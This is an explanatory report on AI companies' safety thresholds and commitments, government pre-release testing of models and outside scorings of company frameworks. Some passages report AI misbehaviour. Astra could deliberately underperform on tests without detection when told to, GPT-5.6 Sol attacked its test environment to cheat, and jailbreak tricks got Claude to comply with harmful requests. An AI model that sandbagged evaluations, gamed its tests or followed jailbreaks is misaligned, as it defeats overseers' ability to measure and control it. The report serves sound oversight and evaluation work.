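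OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system and supervised it without offering any ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts realised that this copy lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked Astra to try the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

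On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. The evidence doesn't neatly fit the threshold's wording. The first condition calls for "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts had tested two, and Irregular's results on the hardest targets count against the model meeting it. OpenAI's framework bases the final decision on a judgement of all the evidence, and the company judged cautiously, though one in more of a hurry could have concluded from the same results that the model fell short.

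As internal safeguards, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, encrypted copies of the model, monitored every use of Astra with tools, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. For the public release, it trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests, added systems that block dangerous answers, and initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested the model with prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding computer system. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

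About one trick prompt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though the blocking systems could then have caught the answer. Four outside firms found no trick serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new tricks, which it then took steps to counter. OpenAI also admits that its monitoring may miss misbehaviour or catch it too late. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. This is awkward for any framework built on thresholds, since the tests only work if the model tries. Testers asked for the evasion in these cases, and the evidence does not show that Astra held back in the tests that mattered.

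OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. They released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work. The company had paused some of Astra's development and continued the rest under tighter controls, a fairly loose interpretation of "halt further development".

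### Should companies set their own thresholds?

The best reason to let developers set their own risk thresholds is that hardly anyone else knows enough to do it well. Even OpenAI struggles with it. While assessing Astra, it replaced two of its three tests for the Critical biological threshold with three new ones. It surveyed 14 outside experts about where to set the pass marks for the new tests, and still calls setting them difficult. A test score written into law in 2024 might well have been measuring the wrong thing by 2026.

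Supporters can also point out that the thresholds developers set for themselves sometimes restrict their work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development, as its framework required. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and the slowdown also delayed research.

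Lawmakers have been partly persuaded to let developers set their own risk thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice define their own risk levels, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds and follow it. In a May notice about how its practices fit these rules, OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

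A critic would answer that the Astra case is weak evidence of self-restraint, because OpenAI slowed down just after one of its models broke into another company's systems and while outsiders were watching closely. The legal obligation for developers to follow their own thresholds does little good if they set them too high.

Critics of self-set thresholds point first to a conflict of interest, since the company that sets the threshold stands to lose money if a model crosses it. The company also runs and interprets the tests, and can rewrite the rules afterwards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped mass manipulation from its framework's critical risks. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026, and the blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many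 people had relied on when making important decisions. Vague wording gives companies even more discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 version, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need before it considered its safeguards against misuse good enough.

Competition makes the problem worse. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. One reckless developer could therefore lower the standards of more careful ones, and no company can prevent this by improving its own policy. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments at the time but said regulation would have to accompany them, Computer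 Weekly reported.

OpenAI says it dropped persuasion from its framework because persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and the company still bans the use of its products for political manipulation. It may relax safeguards in response to a rival only if it confirms the rival's release, announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

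GovAI is probably right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worthless. But companies fix thresholds in advance to constrain later decisions that will be inconvenient, and the Seoul wording lets a company move a threshold just when such a decision arises. The knowledge argument is a good reason for developers to draft thresholds, but a much weaker reason for them to be the only judges of whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic has accepted a little of this. According to its change log, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

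### The shared thresholds that governments promised

In the Seoul leaders' declaration, governments only "note" the companies' promises (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). A day later, on 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), they planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without safeguards, with "the ambition" of developing proposals before the French summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set thresholds at which risks become severe.

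The ministers singled out the danger of models helping non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and of models escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves. They did not mention hacking, the area in which OpenAI first declared a model Critical. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. Zhipu.ai had promised to seek the Chinese government's input on its thresholds, but that government had made no corresponding promise.

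Tech Monitor reported that when the companies signed, nobody had agreed on a common definition of the thresholds. Commenting on the commitments, METR founder Beth Barnes called it "vital to get international agreement on the 'red lines'", Computer Weekly reported. No common set had followed by December 2025, when METR found companies still using their own wording, even for biological weapons, the danger the ministers had described most clearly.

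| Developer | Point at which help with biological weapons crosses a threshold, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background |
| OpenAI (High) | The model gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
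| Microsoft (High) | The model gives meaningful help to experts with a new threat, or to people of medium skill with a known one |
| G42 | The model helps someone with only introductory biology, or helps to design much more damaging weapons |

These thresholds overlap, and a model that crossed one would probably be close to several others. But the baselines differ, so two companies could test equally capable models and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. The United States has since set its own threshold for covered frontier models, but other governments can't adopt its classified benchmark unless Washington shares it.

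## The first government tests of unreleased models, 2024

The Seoul commitments let companies decide how closely outsiders could examine their models. British ministers believed they already had a stronger agreement from Bletchley, under which leading developers would let governments test new models before release. In the first months of 2024, however, most of those developers reportedly did not share their unreleased models. By December, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had jointly tested two unreleased models and published detailed results.

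### Waiting for access

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know how long UK AISI's tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. According to China Daily's summary of the story, people close to the companies urged the institute to work faster and noted that no law obliged the companies to change or delay a product because of its tests. The questions were sensible, since a company can't plan a launch around a test of unknown length. The government replied that it would share findings "as appropriate" and expected developers to deal with any risks before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. This did not settle how long a test would take. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, pointed to the Bletchley understanding, saying "Companies agreed that governments should test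 their models before they are released," as quoted in Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*.

The institute acknowledged that month that it lacked the capacity to test "all released models" and would concentrate on the most advanced, The Guardian reported. Marc Warner, head of the London company Faculty AI, told the newspaper that a government that tried to test everything could build up a backlog. He wanted the institute to set standards that other governments and companies could test against.

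In April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access, to its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had seen the models that developers were about to release, and whether they had made the changes it requested. Donelan said that the institute was testing models before and after release, but that she could not name them because this was "highly commercially sensitive information" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

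Clark's committee, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024. It wrote that if the reports were true, they would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust. It asked the government to list the models it had tested before release, summarise the findings, say whether any developer had declined to make a change, and name any company that had refused access.

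It isn't clear that such a company would have broken a promise. Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit, told the committee that nine developers had agreed to work with governments on testing models before release "for the most extreme risks". The official statement of the summit session contains no promise of access. The committee referred only to a "reported agreement", but Clark went further in its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, saying that developers had agreed at the summit to submit new models to the institute.

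The ministry did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested all the promised models, according to *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. After a general election, the new government answered the committee in January 2025. It said that many details of the institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive and could not be published, according to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*. The law firm Wiggin noted that the government was still working on access agreements for tests before and after release. Some of this secrecy was probably necessary to get access, but it meant that Parliament could not tell whether a British test had ever led a company to change a model.

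Access improved after the spring. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that UK AISI had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with CAISI. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) cites officials as saying that the institute had tested 16 models by November, including one from OpenAI. Some of those models were already public, so the total doesn't show how many the institute tested before release. The count had passed 30 by October 2025, when a minister confirmed that the tests were still voluntary (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

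### The British-American partnership and the August agreements

On 1 April 2024, while most companies were reportedly still holding back, Donelan and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. The memorandum paired UK AISI, which was already testing models, with CAISI, which belonged to the home government of most leading developers. The institutes agreed to develop tests together, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, and explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint test of "a publicly accessible model", according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024).

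The plan for a joint test was modest because the two governments could agree to help each other but could not guarantee access to companies' unreleased models.

At the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI examine major new models before release, according to Feiner's *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*. In their first joint report, the institutes wrote that they planned longer tests after release "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies", so the agreements evidently covered released models too. The published accounts do not specify how long CAISI would have with a model, whether it could switch off safeguards, who would decide that a model was "major", or what would follow from a bad result. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements, according to the newsletter AI Central.

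Within two months of the August agreements, CAISI and UK AISI were testing an unreleased model together, which went beyond the plans in the April memorandum.

### A joint test, step by step

UK AISI begins work before it has access to a model. It first chooses a system that seems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. It then writes the tasks and scoring rules, decides how testers may adjust prompts and tools, and drafts the form of the report, including the kinds of headline claims it expects to make. Reviewers approve all this in advance. The institute compares the practice to preregistration, in which scientists fix a study's plan before collecting data. Its main purpose is to save time once access begins, but it also makes it harder to change what is being tested after seeing the results.

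The developer then provides the model, and the institute allows only staff on a named list to know about the test. It uses one code name for the company and another for the test.

Neither joint report gives the length of the testing period beyond calling it "limited". The first, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gives 10 October as the release date of the version tested, although Anthropic released the model to the public on 22 October. (US AISI was CAISI's name at the time.) If the institutes received the model on 10 October, they had twelve days to test it before the public release.

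Testers started with practice tasks, separate from the real ones. They read the model's attempts, looking for failures caused by the test rather than the model, and changed prompts and tools to fix them. In the biology tests, for instance, CAISI's staff found recurring errors in how the model passed text to its software, and adjusted the software.

In most of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, along with a record of the steps so far. The model replied with its next action, and the program carried it out in a closed environment and included the result in the next message. This continued until the model finished or reached the step limit.

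For hacking tasks, the institutes gave each model ten attempts and counted a task as solved if at least one succeeded. This is more lenient than allowing a single attempt, but it is realistic because an attacker can tell when a break-in has failed and try again.

When the testers checked the results after the full run, UK AISI found that Claude had sometimes reached the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format, so staff counted those attempts as successes. In the test of OpenAI's o1 model two months later, enough faults remained that the institutes went back to the practice tasks and then reran everything.

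The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings early enough for the companies to act on them before launch. The institutes published the Claude report on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 report in December, the month o1 was released.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes tested the Claude model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. Each ran its own tests and compared Claude with models that were already public. The scores are out of date because most of these tasks have long been too easy for newer models, but the tests show what governments could find out at the time.

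CAISI's biology test used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical laboratory work. CAISI compared Claude's answers to these 1,166 questions with those of PhD-level scientists. Claude was clearly worse than the scientists at planning how to copy pieces of DNA, correcting laboratory procedures and reading figures. It matched them at reading tables and slightly beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use biology software. None of the questions concerned biological weapons directly. UK AISI also ran biology tests but published nothing from them.

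UK AISI tested hacking ability with 47 challenges in which the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. It had written 32 of them privately, so that the solutions were unlikely to be in the model's training data. Claude solved 90% of the challenges that a technically skilled person without security experience might manage, and 36% of those at the level of an apprentice with one to three years in the job. The earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 82% and 29%. There were only 14 apprentice-level challenges, so the difference at that level is one extra success.

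UK AISI's staff also tried helping Claude with challenges it had failed. In one, they gave it the right method of attack and part of the code, and it still couldn't write a working program. Such tests are useful because a real attacker would work alongside the model.

CAISI tested hacking ability with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public competitions. Claude solved 32.5% of them, slightly less than the best comparison model, and solved none that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

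To test AI development skills, CAISI asked Claude to improve nine machine-learning programs. On a scale where 0% is the starting program and 100% is the best human result, Claude averaged 57% and its predecessor a little under 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. UK AISI set 14 families of tasks, some of which would take a human expert many hours. Claude did little better than its predecessor on software engineering (66% against 64%) but clearly better on general reasoning. It succeeded only 5% of the time on machine-learning tasks. Testers who read its attempts at one long task found that it often went straight for a plausible solution without running experiments first.

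The most worrying finding came from the safeguard tests, where both institutes used known tricks for getting round a model's refusals and Claude went along with most of the harmful requests. UK AISI had developed one of its attacks against the previous Claude model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, which was also true of other public models. The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October. The decision to release it was defensible because Claude could do little beyond apprentice level, but the same finding would be far more serious for a model with expert hacking skills.

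### OpenAI's o1

The second joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. The institutes ran many of the same tests as in the first report but did not test safeguards, and the version they received lacked some of the public version's protections. It also often made mistakes when using tools or formatting its answers, so the testers had to add ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might do better.

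| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
| Comparison models | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o | Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o |
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (best other model 35%) | 45% (best other model 35%) |
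| UK AISI: hacking, skilled non-expert level | 90% (best other model 82%) | 79% (best other model 90%) |
| UK AISI: hacking, apprentice level | 36% (best other model 29%) | 46% in the summary, 36% in the results (best other model 46%) |

o1 was the best model so far on CAISI's challenges, solving everything that any comparison model had solved plus three more in cryptography. It did slightly worse than Claude on UK AISI's challenges. The institutes ranked the same model differently on the same skill, which is a good reason to have more than one tester. A reader with only one institute's results would have been more confident about o1 than the evidence justified.

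The figures are less reliable than they look for other reasons too. UK AISI's score for o1 at apprentice level is ten points higher in the summary than in the detailed results, and the report does not explain the difference. The upgraded Claude's scores also changed between the two reports, from 32.5% to 35% on Cybench and from 36% to 46% on the apprentice-level challenges, whose number fell from 14 to 13. Small gaps between models on tests of this size are weak evidence of a difference in ability.

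CAISI also had specialists from the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency read records of the models' attempts and assess how realistic the challenges were and how the models' skills might carry over to real attacks. A private tester would find this step hard to copy. In biology, o1 without tools did worse than human experts on everything except reading tables.

Both reports carry the same disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model "is safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had tested a few skills for a short time, using one basic agent design and spending much less than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks. They expected users to find better techniques after release. UK AISI also admitted that some software tasks in the Claude test had not run the planned number of times, and that it might have counted some technical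 failures as failures by the model.

### Which models to test, and when

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, the AI Security Institute concedes that selecting models for testing based on the computing power used to train them could miss other systems that pose a risk. Someone could, for example, train a smaller model specifically for a dangerous task.

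A single test before release is not enough. UK AISI would ideally test a model again whenever its risk might have changed: when it overtakes the previous best model during training, when the developer adds a feature such as web search or lets customers retrain it, and when outsiders find a better way to use it. The developer controls the first two but not the third, so a model can become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing.

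To fit all this into the time before a launch, the institute was trying out three tiers of testing.

| Tier | What testers do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert testing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with experiments on whether people do better with the model's help | Several weeks |

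A model moves to the next tier of tests if its results are worrying or surprising. This makes good use of scarce staff, but it depends on the light tests catching the dangerous models. The institute lists as an open question whether light tests would miss something that more intensive ones would find.

Testers share results with the developer before release, which is how a test is most likely to do some good. If they explain which attacks beat a model's safeguards, the company can strengthen those safeguards. But the institute didn't want to reveal all its methods, and it was still working out how to share findings that touched on national security. It also wanted to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, because a developer given only a list of scores might not know what to do about them.

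### How much access a sound test needs

A tester with only the public interface can miss a lot, because refusals hide some of what the model can do. If the developer runs separate filters, the tester may not know whether the model or a filter blocked a reply. Customers will also have months to find better prompts and tools, and some may be able to retrain the model until it stops refusing.

The joint tests show that a poor set-up can hide some of what a model can do. Claude scored substantially higher on sequence questions when it had access to biology software, and scores on UK AISI's hacking tests rose after the institute repaired a faulty tool.

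The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers for several things beyond the version they plan to release:

- a copy trained only to be helpful, which doesn't refuse harmful requests
- the ability to switch other safeguards on and off
- an interface for giving the model extra training
- regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, including the company's own test results

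The list doesn't include model weights. With an interface for extra training, testers can retrain a model that stays on the company's computers. This gives them much of the benefit of having their own copy, with less risk of theft.

Companies gave outside testers different levels of access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critical post on Anthropic's June 2024 release, argues that UK AISI seems to have had only "maximally shallow access" to that model, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This argument relies on what Anthropic left out, so it is weak evidence about that test. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. Still, the fact that a company gave a government early access doesn't show whether the government could run a serious test.

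How much access testers need depends on what they want to conclude. If a model tested through its ordinary interface breaks into a well-defended system, it has that ability, and deeper access would add little. A failure is less conclusive, so deeper access matters most for findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It matters less when the tasks themselves are harmless, as in LAB-Bench, because the model is unlikely to refuse them.

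Developers have fair reasons to hesitate to share unreleased models, and security is probably the strongest. A copy that never refuses is the most dangerous version of a model, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. The institute accepts that its work could produce systems riskier than the ones it received. It responded by regularly trying to break into its own computers, limiting who can see what, and using code names.

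Companies don't want their plans or methods to reach competitors, and the institute wants companies to promise not to record its tests. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the scores would no longer be a good measure of what the model can do.

Delay is harder to resolve, because deeper tests take longer and a company loses money and perhaps its lead while it waits. More testers could lengthen the delay. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 article from a Washington research organisation, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark calling outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", but warns that companies could face overlapping and confusing tests if every government develops its own. Joint tests like those of 2024 help a little, since one period of access served two governments.

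UK AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on an earlier model that closely resembles the one due for release. This would give testers several more weeks without delaying the launch. However, extra training late in development can change what a model is able to do, and the institute had not yet worked out how to define sufficient similarity or check for it.

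## Whether companies kept their commitments, 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, two governments had examined unreleased models, but only on terms each company accepted. The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required every signatory to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Most of the leading American developers did so. Eight of the twenty signatories still had not by the end of 2025, and several of the companies that did publish have since loosened their frameworks, including the promise to halt.

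### The Paris deadline

The Seoul signatories appointed nobody to check who met the deadline, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders. An early version of METR's list, made while OpenAI still labelled its framework a beta, has eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI but none from Nvidia, which had only just joined. xAI finished its framework in August 2025, and Nvidia had also published one by December, when METR counted twelve.

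METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR puts IBM and Samsung in a separate group. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without explaining how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

Some of these gaps matter more than others. Inflection lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, and a phone maker's on-device models are probably a long way from helping anyone build a weapon. Mistral and Zhipu are harder to excuse, because both still train large general-purpose models. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, neither had published a framework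 by 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The index lists Zhipu under its newer name, Z.ai. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework, so it may have one that the public can't read, although it promised at Seoul to publish it. The index covers only nine companies, so one of the other missing signatories could have published since December without appearing in its results.

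In a November 2025 table, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented their frameworks and that OpenAI was still implementing its own. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. The entries for Anthropic and xAI rest on the companies' own survey answers.

xAI's answer is hard to square with what the company did that summer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4's hacking scores were also above the thresholds in xAI's February draft. The final version, published a month after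 the release, no longer contained those thresholds.

### Three attempts to score the companies

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the original wording of the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers and whether it limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

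The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that then consisted of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their agreements with CAISI.

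Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average is 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers list with a score of zero in one place and full marks in another. Whichever score is correct, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point.

Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their commitments. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-made content was 92%, but half the companies got the points automatically because they made no image or audio models. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned its point on protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

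One objection to the method is that a company scores zero if it keeps a promise but publishes no evidence of it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that for each weight-security indicator, public documents showed that at least one company met it, so the others could presumably disclose more without much risk.

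Companies have also judged themselves more favorably than researchers have. Meta counted its publications about its models as information sharing, while the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Meta's reading isn't absurd, but it would make the promise to share information the same as the separate promise to report publicly. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

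The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House mostly recorded what careful companies were already doing.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French non-profit SaferAI, rated the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored only what companies wrote in the frameworks. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores range from 0% for a criterion the company doesn't mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. A firm promise scores higher than wording such as "we may consider".

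By this measure every framework did badly. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept in terms an outsider could verify. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

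The criteria hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. The researchers call them aspirational and concede that low scores may be natural at this stage. But they also built a hypothetical framework from the best-scoring treatment of each criterion, and it reached 54%, three times the median. This result is more informative because it compares companies with what their peers had already put in writing.

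The rating also has more serious weaknesses. It measures only whether a commitment is present, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. It takes every framework at face value, so a careful company with a short document may rank below a careless one with a long document. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's.

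The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. The institute also sent companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu completed. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the results, and no company got more than a C+.

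| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Written framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety index, December 2025 (Future of Life Institute, out of 4.3) | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
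| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not scored | Not scored |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Did not sign | No framework | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No framework | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No framework | Not scored | 0.33 |

Every company in both editions of the index except Meta scored lower in the later one. Some of the drop may come from changes to the index, since the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and one new expert joined the panel. The tiny changes at the top of the table are probably noise.

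The findings on testing are the most relevant to the Seoul promises. The reviewers found that no company had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people do harm, and that almost none had secured a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it reported that the tests finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for a time. The Seoul companies had promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, so this is a gap even for one of the best performers.

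The index has weaknesses of its own. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice using public evidence. The institute is also an advocate, and two of the index's ten indicators on information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company can reasonably decline to do either without breaking a promise. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers of the previous edition found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely. That criticism is fair, but it also goes further than the commitments.

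The three scorings are not independent of each other. For safety frameworks, the institute took its indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI, and its own panel did only the grading. The rankings also depend heavily on what each group chose to count. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the wording of its framework, but Google DeepMind is well ahead when research and model documentation are also counted. All three scorings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but found large gaps at both companies.

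### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken promise concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without publishing a model card. It called the release experimental but within days opened the model to all users of the free Gemini app. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's product lead, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model was no longer experimental.

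Google published a short model card on 16 April, with little information on dangerous capabilities. It published a fuller account of its dangerous capability tests on 28 April, almost five weeks after the model's release.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They objected to the late report and to Google not saying whether any government had helped to test the model. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders involved in testing each release.

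Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, some of them by UK AISI and other outside testers. It told TIME that UK AISI had received the model only after its release. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reportedly been the only leading developer to give the institute early access.

Google has a stronger case than the parliamentarians under the wording of the Seoul text. The companies promised to assess risks before release, and Google maintains that it did. They also promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how governments take part, "if at all", but they set no deadline for a report on a particular model. The parliamentarians would have had a stronger case under the White House commitments, which Google signed in the first round. Those call for public reports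 that include a model's safety evaluations, though they also set no date.

Still, the parliamentarians had found a real weakness. A safety report published when millions of people are already using a model can't influence the decision to release it. And if a company may call a worldwide launch an experiment, it can choose when its pre-deployment duties begin. Their first request, for a plain definition of deployment, would have easily closed that loophole.

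### What happened to the promise to halt

In Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Few ever wrote the whole promise into a framework. When METR compared the companies' frameworks, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had conditions for halting both development and deployment, and Cohere had no conditions for halting either.

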